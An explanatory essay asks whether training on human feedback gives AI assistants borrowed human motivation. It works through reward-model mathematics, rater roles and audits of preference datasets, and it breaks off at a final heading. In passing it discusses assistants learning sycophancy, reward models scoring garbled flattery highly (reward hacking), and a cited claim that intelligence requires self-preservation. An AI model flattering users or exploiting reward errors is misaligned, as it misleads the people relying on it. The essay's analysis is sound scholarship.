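# Does training on human feedback give AI models borrowed human motivation?

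## The claim that current AI works without motivation, and the objection from human feedback

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude follow instructions in ordinary language to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. Each runs on a large language model, a program that learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Nobody built hunger, curiosity or a need for company into these programs, yet they are capable. Some writers take this as proof that intelligence does not need human-like motivation. Others raise the feedback objection, which is that developers also train assistants on people's judgements of which answers are good and which are bad. On this view, the assistants got motivation from people through that training, so their abilities don't show that intelligence can do without it.

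No single work sets out the objection in full. A reader has to piece it together from a survey of AI agents, a philosophical article about belief, a short paper on whether intelligence needs a body, and a blog post.

Whether current AI works without motivation depends largely on what counts as motivation. Psychologists use the word for the process that initiates, guides and maintains goal-oriented behaviour. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) applies this usage to AI by looking only at what a model does, leaving aside whether it feels anything. Motivation here likewise means whatever starts, directs and sustains a system's pursuit of some outcomes over others, judged by its role. Evaluative motivation, a narrower term, means the tendency to act on judgements that some things are better than others. These definitions are broad enough that even a chess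 program has motivation, since it pursues winning over losing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper on the dangers of AI agents, uses chess as its example of a goal-directed machine.

### What intelligence is supposed to need

A necessity claim holds that no system can be generally intelligent without a certain kind of motivation. People who make such claims have very different motives in mind, and a distinction from Steven Byrnes, in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (revised 2026) helps sort them. Byrnes, who works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) built on the brain's principles, divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts life with no knowledge. The much smaller Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, sends the reward signals that shape the learning.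 For Byrnes, an innate drive is a component of that reward, and it is what ultimately makes some things attractive or unpleasant in themselves. Wanting to get out of debt is not an innate drive, because a person has to learn what debt is first.

He then sorts the drives that a builder of brain-like AGI might put in:

- **Category A** holds whatever is plausibly essential for general intelligence. Curiosity is the main candidate, with a drive to attend to things like human speech as another. Byrnes puts a question mark after both.
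- **Category B** holds everything else in a typical human: kindness to friends, guilt, disgust, hunger, fear of spiders.
- **Category C** holds anything else a programmer might invent, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance or to predict stock prices correctly.

Byrnes cites high-functioning sociopaths as evidence that kindness belongs in B. They understand language, science and other people, and they carry out elaborate plans. Anyone would call an AI with their abilities an AGI, yet their social instincts are far from typical. Byrnes concedes that they have some, since they find manipulating people more interesting than manipulating toys. The example therefore shows that general intelligence doesn't require the usual social instincts, but it is weaker support for his broader conclusion that no part of them is essential.

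Byrnes argues that a learning system that knows nothing can't tell which information will prove useful, so it needs a curiosity drive to make it explore. A more capable system may later explore without such a drive. For example, an AGI that already understands the world and is trying to invent a better solar cell could look for surprises because it has learned that doing so helps. Byrnes therefore thinks designers will need a curiosity drive early in training and can probably switch it off afterwards.

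Other writers require much more. Minai (2025), in *Position Paper*, holds that any generally intelligent agent must have curiosity, a sense of self-preservation and a need to achieve its own goals, because without them it could not succeed in a hazardous and changing world. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error from rewards), names only one requirement, having a goal, but treats it as part of the definition of intelligence. He calls it "the essence of intelligence" in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). Minai's claim also rests partly on a definition, since he defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment, and adds that the agent does so on its own behalf. The field has not settled the matter. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) lists the need for internally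 generated goals among its most contested questions.

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, count motivation among four properties of intelligence, along with prediction, an understanding of causality and learning from experience. They reason that intelligence involves accomplishing goals, and that an agent cannot act towards a goal unless it can rank what it perceives as better or worse with respect to that goal. Prediction alone cannot supply this ranking, because it provides only patterns and correlations among symbols.

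Ma and Narayanan support their list by taking five published definitions of intelligence and arguing that a system with all four properties would satisfy each of them. That makes the four jointly sufficient, but it doesn't show that motivation is necessary. The case for necessity has to rest on the point about ranking. If intelligence means achieving goals, that point looks right, but the motivation Ma and Narayanan require is minimal and only evaluative. They say that an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions could be intelligent, and they class emotion and the ability to create new goals as features of humans, not of intelligence.

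### The benefits of curiosity without the drive

Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, thinks many necessity claims rest on a confusion. In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, he separates three things called curiosity: the behaviour of noticing a surprise, staying with it and working out an explanation; the drive evolution gave people that produces this behaviour; and people's enjoyment of curiosity and the value they place on it for its own sake. A mind that has to learn about the world probably needs the behaviour, but that doesn't mean it needs the drive, let alone that it will value curiosity as people do.

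Soares makes the same argument about survival. A robot could work out that it will never fetch the coffee if it walks in front of a truck, and discard any plan that involves doing so, without fearing death.

One of his readers objects that a superintelligence could plan its way into curious behaviour, but that this doesn't explain how it became superintelligent. As noted above, Byrnes thinks it probably needed the drive to get there. Byrnes's view is broadly compatible with Soares's, since a mind may need the drive to become intelligent but no longer need it afterwards.

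Soares does not contradict Ma and Narayanan either. He remarks in a footnote that it is hard to achieve goals without in some very general sense trying to achieve them. So he accepts something close to evaluative motivation but rejects the step from there to human drives. Anyone who says that AI shows motivation to be unnecessary should therefore specify which kind of motivation they mean.

### The existence-proof argument

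Another commenter on Soares's essay takes the point further, using AI systems as evidence. The commenter argues that curiosity benefits an animal when its world is neither fully predictable nor hopelessly random, when it can remember what it finds, and when it lives long enough for the learning to be worth the effort. Artificial networks can share experience across thousands of copies and learn from human records, so they may manage with very crude random exploration, or with none. The commenter makes a similar argument about play. A kitten has to practise pouncing because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into its skull, whereas engineers can copy a trained network into as many robot cats as they like. The final example is GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that performs well although its architecture makes no explicit provision for such drives.

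Stripped to its form, the argument is short:

1. The system has the ability.
2. The system lacks the motive.
3. Therefore the ability does not require the motive.

The argument is valid. A single counterexample refutes a claim about every intelligent system, so one capable assistant without the motive would be enough. But it is hard to find one system and one motive for which both premises are true.

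Sutton would reject premise 1. He thinks language models lack goals and concludes that they are not intelligent, however well they mimic people who are. This protects his necessity claim, but if nothing counts as intelligent without a goal, no goalless system could be a counterexample, whatever it could do. People who cite AI assistants usually have in mind the ability to do science or write programs, and they can restate the argument in terms of those abilities instead of intelligence.

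Byrnes can respond differently, by limiting the scope of his claim. When a reader asked whether the helpfulness of current language models was relevant to his view, he replied that it was not, because language models differ too much from brain-like AGI. He could say the same of an assistant that lacks curiosity. His claim concerns systems that learn from scratch under a reward signal, and language models are a poor test of it because they first learn from a large body of text.

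As for premise 2, GPT-4's architecture makes no provision for drives, but the commenter also says that any drives a system needs are better learned in training than designed in. This supports the conclusion that engineers need not build drives in by hand, but not that a system can do without motivation. For that, the finished assistant would have to lack the motive altogether, whether learned or designed, and that depends on its training.

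### How developers make an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of one, at each point in a text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, explains that a calculation then measures how surprising the actual token was, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make it less surprising. This happens across trillions of tokens. People wrote the text, but nobody has to grade the model's predictions, because the text contains the right answer.

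The result is a base model, a language model with no training beyond prediction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, received the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied George W. Bush, then kept going as if continuing a document, with text about the governor of Florida, John McCain's later defeat and an executive order on faith-based organisations. Base models can still be used to get things done. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out, a person can write goals into the input and have the model produce what someone with those goals would presumably have written next. The goal then comes from the input text and changes when the text does.

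Post-training is everything developers do to turn a base model into an assistant or agent. It can include training on example questions and answers, rewarding the model for completing tasks, and training on people's opinions of its output. In *The space of minds* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes that most of the training signal comes from imitating human text, that rewards for solving tasks add to this, and that companies increasingly select models by large-scale tests of what keeps users coming back.

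The objection is named for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is part of post-training. People rate or compare a model's answers. Developers use those judgements to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and then adjust the language model until it tends to produce answers that score well. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the method suits qualities that people recognise easily but find hard to write down as rules. Some related methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, train on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. The objection also applies to these methods, because human preferences still shape the assistant.

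### The feedback objection

The full objection is as follows. Pretraining leaves a model with no ranking of answers as better or worse. Human raters supply one, and training makes the model's behaviour follow it. To act on such a ranking is to have evaluative motivation. So the assistant has evaluative motivation that came from people, and premise 2 of the existence-proof argument is false of it.

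Ma and Narayanan make most of the points needed for the objection from human feedback. They say that a purely predictive model has no ordering of good and bad, and they give RLHF as an example of how a system could acquire one. They don't conclude that assistants trained with RLHF have such an ordering, but what they say comes close to implying it.

A base model does rank possible continuations by how likely they are. Patel suggested to Sutton that predicting the next token is itself a goal. Sutton disagreed, arguing that a system that only predicts the tokens coming at it has no influence on them. Sutton seems right that judging a continuation likely is different from preferring it. A base model gives an error a high probability in settings where people often make it, and nothing in its training marks the error as bad.

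The idea that feedback supplies motivation appears most openly in *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey that borrows the psychologist B. J. Fogg's theory that a person acts when ability, motivation and a trigger coincide. The survey matches ability to pretraining, motivation to reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, and the trigger to the user's prompt. It labels RLHF "internalized motivation shaping", but does not test whether this classification is correct. The label is also doubtful. The survey reserves "internalized" for methods that use a reward model, and calls Direct Preference Optimization "extrinsic" because it does not use one. But a reward model is a separate piece of software used during training, so its use does not establish that the finished assistant has internalised anything.

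*Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar but more careful argument about belief. It argues that the internal states of a purely pretrained model are not beliefs, even when they represent the world accurately. A belief is defective if it is false, but these states are defective only if they predict text badly. RLHF can change this. If raters reward truthful answers, training selects states for their contribution to truthfulness, and the states acquire "a new goal". The argument would be very nearly the feedback objection if it were about better answers instead of true ones. But a goal in this sense is a standard for judging the states, based on what they were selected for, and a state can be subject to a standard even if nothing in the system pushes towards meeting it.

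Karpathy puts it more bluntly, writing that the model "deeply craves an upvote from the average user". The remark is informal and is best read as a guess about what the selection pressure produces. It also differs from the version above, because a model that pursues approval has a different motive from one that pursues good answers, even if raters helped shape both.

The objection is strong against someone who cites assistants to show that intelligence needs no evaluative motivation, provided that the training works as described, but much weaker against someone who says only that intelligence does not need curiosity, self-preservation or affection. Ratings of answers could well teach a model to favour helpful answers over unhelpful ones, but a further argument is needed to show that they teach curiosity. Soares's distinction makes that argument harder to give, because an assistant that asks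 good questions may have learned the behaviour without the drive. A defender of the existence-proof argument can therefore concede that the assistant has some borrowed motivation and still insist that it lacks the motive in dispute.

Critics can also reply that models take on human drives by learning to predict human-written text. This pretraining objection would apply even to a model trained without raters.

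### Absent, borrowed or its own

Disputes about an assistant's motivation tend to end in one of three verdicts, and each has different consequences for a necessity claim.

Current AI systems may lack the motivation. *Bridging the Gap* (2025), a paper on what AI lacks compared with biological minds, says that they do not act unless instructed and have no intrinsic motivation to reduce uncertainty or seek out missing information. Minai likewise calls language models passive. If this is right, premise 2 is true, and a defender of the necessity claim has to deny that assistants have the ability in question, which was easier when assistants did less. But the point about instructions is weaker than it looks, because it concerns only what starts the pursuit. A system that waits for an instruction may still favour some outcomes over others once it has one.

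Some experimental evidence counts against the claim that current AI works without motivation. Nahum and colleagues asked five language models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The ratings were fairly stable, with coding tasks near the top and chores like counting to a billion near the bottom. In separate sessions, the models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher. Telling a model that a task was futile or meaningless lowered its effort and the quality of its work, as scored by another language model. If motivation is defined only by its role, these results are some evidence that the models have it. They are little help in finding out where it came from, because the study included no base models for comparison. A model could also have learned from human text how people talk about dull work and how they do it.

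If the motivation is borrowed, the assistant pursues some outcomes over others because human raters ranked them. Premise 2 is then false for evaluative motivation, and the assistant is no longer a counterexample to the claim that intelligence needs such motivation. But it isn't evidence for the claim either, because we would expect to find a capable system with a motive whether or not the motive was necessary. Similarly, a basketball player with red hair is no evidence that the game requires red hair. Anyone who agrees with Minai that intelligence requires an agent to have its own goals will still say that assistants lack what matters, because their goals are borrowed.

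The last possibility is that the motivation is the assistant's own, whatever its source. One reason to think so is that people did not choose their starting motives either. Byrnes traces human drives to circuits that the genome specifies, and *What General Intelligence Requires* says that human goals grow out of biological drives, social pressures and earlier goals. If a child's ambitions can be the child's own even though parents and teachers encouraged them, an assistant's motivation can also be its own even though it originated in other people's approval. Philosophers' theories of desire disagree about what else this would require. Whether the motivation is borrowed or owned doesn't matter for the claim that intelligence needs evaluative motivation, since premise 2 fails either way. It matters a lot for a claim like Minai's, because an assistant with goals of its own would have at least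 part of what he says every general intelligence must have, and nobody could then cite it as a system that works without such goals.

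## How human judgements become a reward score

The judgements behind the feedback objection reach an assistant as numbers, and an assistant can borrow from its raters only what survives the conversion.

Suppose a user shows an assistant a weak business plan and asks what it thinks. One reply points out that the business would lose money on every sale, while another flatters the user by praising the idea.

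### From a prompt to a recorded choice

Both replies usually come from the model in training or a recent version of it, so the rater is only picking out the candid reply, which the model could already produce. Developers ask people to compare replies rather than write them because, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

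Most raters for the most popular assistants are paid professionals. A developer typically hires them through a data company and agrees with it on written instructions, which can be long and cover many priorities and awkward cases. The raters' choices then arrive in weekly batches, over about six weeks for a small contract of around $500,000. Developers expect to discard more data from the early batches than from the later ones. Little of this work is public, and as of 2026 no openly released model comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it.

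The rater reads the conversation and marks a scale. On a five-point scale, 1 might mean that reply A is much better, 3 that the two are tied, and 5 that B is much better. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which doesn't allow a tie. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only which reply the rater chose. For Llama 2, Meta required a bigger gap between the two replies' scores when the rater's preference was stronger, but it dropped this for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

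The chosen reply only has to be better than the other one, so it may not be good. If both replies had flattered the user, the rater would still have chosen one of them.

Ordinary users also supply some comparisons, when an app shows them two answers and asks which they prefer. Lambert lists it as an open question whether the person who wrote a prompt should also rate the answers, because that may encourage sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. Someone who wrote a business plan, for example, may take criticism of it less calmly than a stranger would.

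### From choices to scores

Developers use the recorded choices to train the reward model. They usually start from a language model and add a small final layer that converts the network's internal state at the end of a reply into one number, the score. The model processes the business plan together with the candid reply and produces one score, then does the same with the flattering reply. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns the two scores into a prediction about raters:

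P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies to the same prompt, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The prediction is 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as r(A) − r(B) grows.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Lambert's textbook, also known as the RLHF Book, derives the loss for a single comparison, which is the quantity that training reduces:

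Loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the two replies have the same score, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the chosen reply scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore changes the model a lot when it ranks a pair wrongly and very little when it already predicts the choice well.

Now suppose that 100 raters compare the two replies to the business plan, and 70 prefer the candid one. Let d be the candid reply's score minus the flattering reply's score. The average loss over the 100 choices is:

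−0.7 ln σ(d) − 0.3 ln σ(−d)

The slope of this expression is σ(d) − 0.7, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.7, where the predicted share of raters equals the actual share. Solving for d gives a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The 30 people who preferred flattery affect the result only by making the gap smaller than it would have been without them.

A developer may have just one choice for any given pair, in which case the averaging happens across many similar pairs. Developers can also get several comparisons from one prompt. For InstructGPT, a 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI had raters rank four to nine replies at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. It averaged the loss over each prompt's pairs so that prompts with more replies would not dominate.

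Only differences between scores are meaningful. Scores of 3.00 and 2.15 fit the 100 choices exactly as well as scores of −5.00 and −5.85. Oakland University's *Reward Model Training Demo* notes that, in general, adding the same constant to every response's score changes no predicted preference. Since raters compare replies to the same prompt, the constant could even differ between prompts. A score of 3 therefore doesn't mean that a reply is good. A rater may think both replies are poor, or may not care about either, but the formula can't represent that.

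The size of the gap reflects how many raters agreed, not how much was at stake. All 100 raters might prefer a reply without a spelling mistake to the same reply with one. In that case the loss keeps falling however large the gap gets, so the gap keeps growing until training stops. It could end up larger than the 0.85 gap for candour, even though the user's savings may depend on the candour.

### What the score keeps and what it loses

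The score reflects which answer people preferred on average, but omits most of their reasons. Of the 70 raters who chose the candid reply, some may value honesty, some may dislike a gushing tone, and some may have noticed only that the reply was shorter, yet their choices are all recorded the same way. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which raters were more forgiving of factual errors than of short answers or bad grammar. Someone who saw only the choices could think raters had judged an answer's accuracy when they had simply liked its polished prose.

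The reward score also loses information about disagreement between people. A 70–30 split in favour of a candid reply over an encouraging one could mean that 70 people firmly want candour and 30 firmly want encouragement, or that all 100 are nearly indifferent and would each pick the candid reply seven times out of ten. The fitted difference in reward between the two replies is 0.85 in both cases.

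RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* adds that preferences drift, depend on how the question is framed, and can be intransitive, meaning that people prefer A to B and B to C but also C to A. No set of single scores can represent such a loop. It can arise even when every rater is consistent. Suppose there is also a gentle reply, which mentions the plan's flaw softly, and that the raters fall into three equal groups:

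| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Candid | Gentle | Flattering |
| One third | Gentle | Flattering | Candid |
| One third | Flattering | Candid | Gentle |

Two thirds of the raters prefer a candid answer to a gentle one, two thirds prefer a gentle answer to a flattering one, and two thirds prefer a flattering answer to a candid one. The scores that best fit these preferences are all equal, so the reward model predicts an even split on every pair instead of the actual two-to-one split.

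*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) reports that a minority of economists think preferences are prohibitively hard to measure because people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, a rater might enjoy flattery but wish they didn't, and choose the candid reply for that reason. The record would show a preference for candour but not the rater's conflict.

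Still, a reward model can recover some of what each record leaves out. If raters value honesty, honest replies will tend to win whether they are long or short, warm or cold, and training on thousands of comparisons can pick up the pattern. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this. They extracted recurring differences between replies, or features, without using raters' explanations, then checked them against 5,000 comparisons that had explanations. In 60% of cases, at least one of the features active in the comparison matched the rater's stated reason, against 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. So the data contain information about raters' reasons, but in the form of what raters tend to favour, which doesn't settle why they favour it.

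### Making an evaluation and being moved by it

A rater can correctly judge the candid reply to be better without caring whether the user's business fails, just as a dog show judge can rank terriers without wanting to own one. The rater may do the work for the pay, out of an interest in AI or in the hope of finishing early, but the record includes neither these motives nor the rater's needs. The user might lose their savings, but the rater has no money in the business and will never meet the user. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues criticise RLHF on similar grounds, pointing out that raters judge examples of harm "in the lab", away from the settings in which harm occurs.

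The reward model contains an evaluation in an even weaker sense. It gives the candid reply a higher score, but it doesn't write replies, seek out candid ones or do anything else with the score. So it has no evaluative motivation on its own. If the finished assistant has any, it must come from the later training that uses the scores.

A defender of the feedback objection can accept all of this, since the objection does not require the rater to have cared about the user. But the record contains only the raters' choices. This is a serious problem for anyone who claims that ratings passed on human curiosity, affection or fear, even though those motives may have influenced some of the choices.

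### Whose judgement the record contains

A rater's judgement may not express the rater's own values. Steve Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles that raters might have. On the extension model, raters answer as the system's designers would, and the designers can overrule any answer they disagree with. On the evidence model, raters provide independent evidence about questions such as whether an answer is true or whether a community would find it offensive. On the authority model, raters have a right to a say because they represent the public, a little like a jury or a small legislature.

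A rater's choice can depend on whether they are asked to give their own preference or to apply the company's instructions. A rater who likes encouragement should choose the flattering reply if asked which one they prefer, but the candid reply if their job is to apply instructions that say assistants should warn users about serious flaws.

Coyne classes the InstructGPT project under the extension model. Its researchers wrote in 2022 that "we are aligning to our preferences", by which they meant their own and, by proxy, OpenAI's. They wrote the raters' instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers said that they mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and they did not select raters for agreement. Coyne classes their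 project under the evidence model.

Neither project kept to a single approach. OpenAI also tested applicants' ability to spot speech that different groups would find sensitive, which looks more like a search for independent evidence. Anthropic ran an online channel for discussing hard cases, so its staff's views could affect the raters' judgements. Coyne also points out that raters told to make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" aren't told whose standard to use. Some may apply what they take to be company policy while others apply their own values, and the reward model then averages the two. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues blame such vague criteria for inconsistent standards.

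If the extension model is right for a given assistant, the ranking is mainly the company's, and the raters are more like clerks applying a rule. The feedback objection still holds, because people wrote the rule. But the phrase "borrowed human motivation" then suggests too much. A company may want candid answers because it fears lawsuits or wants repeat customers, and an assistant trained on its policy would learn to favour candour without acquiring anyone's love of honesty.

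Even when raters are free to use their own values, their choices also depend on their beliefs. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly may prefer the cliff road, while one who expects mistakes may prefer the longer road, even though both want the passengers to arrive quickly and safely.

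One experiment tested the idea with videos from a driving simulator. One group first watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster legal drive and a more cautious one, also legal. After attention checks, the analysis covered 46 people in each group. Those who had seen the crash favoured the cautious drives more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis also used only answers that people reported giving with extremely high confidence.

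The study shows that beliefs can affect comparisons, but not how large the effect is for chat assistants. Something similar could happen with the business plan. A rater who thinks the assistant often gets its sums wrong might avoid the candid reply because mistaken criticism could ruin a good business, not because the rater likes flattery.

### What audits of the data have found

Researchers have also examined preference datasets directly. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, drew up a list of seven groups of human values from journals in philosophy and the social study of science. Five researchers then labelled 6,501 entries from HH-RLHF, the dataset that Anthropic had released in 2022. On a trial set of 200 entries, their agreement was high (0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect). Information-related values dominated:

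| Value group | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 36.96% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.75% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.52% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.61% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.09% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.94% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.12% |

Obi and colleagues' labels largely follow the subject of the conversation, so we can't conclude from them that raters cared about information and not about justice. A question about where to get a flu vaccination counts as information seeking, and a question about which branch of the military has the most personnel counts as wisdom and knowledge. When the team trained a classifier to label the whole dataset, wisdom and knowledge accounted for 33.84% of the chosen entries and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice and rights for 1.76% of each. If raters had been rewarding one value over another,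 the chosen and rejected shares should differ. The audit is good evidence that the data gave raters few chances to express a view about justice, but little evidence of what that view would have been.

Movva and colleagues' newer audit of seven datasets separates these two questions. It first identifies how the replies in each pair differ. If no pair differs in candour, a reward model cannot learn from the choices whether raters value it. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks complicated differences into a short list of recurring features, and had a language model describe each feature. They then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen, with length held constant. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so the results concern matters of taste, advice and values.

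| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a public site for comparing models | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM, conversations about values and contested topics | Declines to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment, conversations about values | Frames things optimistically and leaves out criticism | +12 |
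| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |

Raters' preferences differed between datasets. HH-RLHF raters preferred replies that refused unethical requests, while LMArena users tended to vote against refusals even when the other reply was toxic. Replies that took a critical stance did better on Reddit but worse in Community Alignment. The share of raters who prefer candour about the business plan, assumed to be 70 of 100, would also depend on who was asked. Developers often mix several such datasets, so the resulting score may not match the preferences of any actual group of people.

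Some apparent preferences are accidents of the data. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a reply's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the questions. A reward model could still learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, even where it is relevant, though few of the raters disliked the topic.

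Developers can also overrule the raters. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 LMArena choices in which users had preferred an unsafe reply to a refusal. This raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. The score then reflects the developer's view where the two disagree.

A reward model may also fail to reproduce the choices it learned from. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared a small open reward model before and after training on the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 Turbo label every entry for 19 features, then estimated how many points each feature added to the score, allowing for differences between prompts. Before training, a harmless reply scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one, other things being equal. Afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher, which under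 the Bradley-Terry formula corresponds to a predicted preference of about 89%. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points. Training therefore moved the scores towards what the raters were meant to reward, though eloquence still raised them.

After training, the reward model still gave the higher score to the reply that the human had rejected in 26% of pairs, down from 43% before training. In 8% of pairs, its scores matched the human's choice before training but not afterwards. Inconsistent or careless human choices probably explain some of the mismatches. GPT-4 Turbo, judging separately, chose the same reply as the human in 86% of the pairs where the reward model's scores matched the human's choice both before and after training, but in only 34% of those where they matched neither time. The reward model was tiny by current standards, so 26% is not a good estimate for the reward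 models that leading companies use now.

The score depends on the reward model's base model as well as on the raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models trained on identical preference data still differ in their values according to their base model. Lambert and colleagues describe a reward model as a target for optimisation, not as an accurate picture of human values. Developers train the assistant against that target, including its errors.

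## How a reward score changes the model

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how likely it is to produce each possible next token. Reward scores affect the assistant only by changing those weights.

### One training step

Suppose the assistant starts with a 20% chance of giving the candid reply to the business plan and an 80% chance of the flattering one. Each "reply" here stands for a group of similar replies, because any exact wording of a few hundred words is very unlikely. Suppose also that the flattering reply scores 0 and the candid one 0.85, which keeps the gap from the raters' 70–30 split.

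A training step then goes like this:

1. The assistant writes several replies to the prompt. With five, we would expect about one candid reply and four flattering ones.
2. The reward model scores them: 0.85 for the candid reply and 0 for each of the others.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average, 0.17. This leaves +0.68 for the candid reply and −0.17 for each flattering one.
4. The software adjusts the weights so that replies with a positive result become likelier and replies with a negative result become less likely, in proportion to the size of the result.

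Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) use this version of the method in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Repeating the method without limit would push the probability of the candid reply towards 100%.

To prevent this, developers usually subtract a penalty from each score before step 3. The penalty is based on a comparison with a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. For each reply, it equals β ln(π/π_ref), where π is the reply's current probability, π_ref is its probability under the reference model, and β is a number the developer chooses. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference is most often a model already trained on example instructions and answers, not a base model.

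With β at 0.5, the scores after the penalty change as the candid reply becomes likelier:

| Probability of the candid reply | Candid score after penalty | Flattering score after penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 58% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 70% | 0.22 | 0.49 |

At 58% the two replies do equally well, so training has no reason to move further. Above that, it pushes back towards flattery.

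### The objective and its solution

Over all prompts x and replies y, training looks for the model π that maximises:

average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the replies that the new model produces. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. The best possible model has an exact formula:

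π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The new probability is the old one times exp(r/β), divided by Z(x) so that all the probabilities add up to 1. For a single prompt, the objective equals β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence in the second is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* maximizes the objective.

For the business plan, the candid reply gets 0.2 × exp(0.85/0.5), or about 1.09, and the flattering reply gets 0.8 × exp(0), or 0.8. Dividing 1.09 by the total gives 0.58, as in the table.

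70% of the raters preferred candour, but the assistant is candid 58% of the time. A β of 0.38 would have made it candid 70% of the time, and a β of 0.1 would have made it candid 99.9% of the time. The ratings don't determine β. The raters decide which reply becomes more likely, but how strongly the assistant favours it is partly an engineering decision. The assistant still flatters the user in 42% of cases, although the candid reply scores higher every time, so any motivation it has to be candid is weak.

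Now suppose that the reward model mistakenly gives 2 more points to a garbled page of brackets and compliments than to the flattering reply. The starting model produces such a page one time in a billion. Multiplying that probability by exp(2/0.5), about 55, and rescaling gives roughly 3 in 100 million. Users would almost never see the garbled reply, even though it has the highest score of the three.

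In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as a rule for updating beliefs. The starting model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and the trained model combines the two. Without the penalty, the best solution would put all its probability on the highest-scoring reply, even if the scores captured people's preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues conclude that RLHF works because it stays close to a target distribution, and that people give reward maximisation too much credit.

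On their reading, the assistant looks more like a revised predictor than something that strives for reward. But the formula specifies only how often an ideally trained model gives each reply. Two models could give the same replies equally often but arrive at them differently, one by checking the plan's arithmetic and the other by working out what a rater would like.

The formula also has no term specific to people. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the same objective applies when a program checks whether an answer is correct, and that only the source of r changes. Any human content has to come from the scores or the starting model.

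### Training on the comparisons directly

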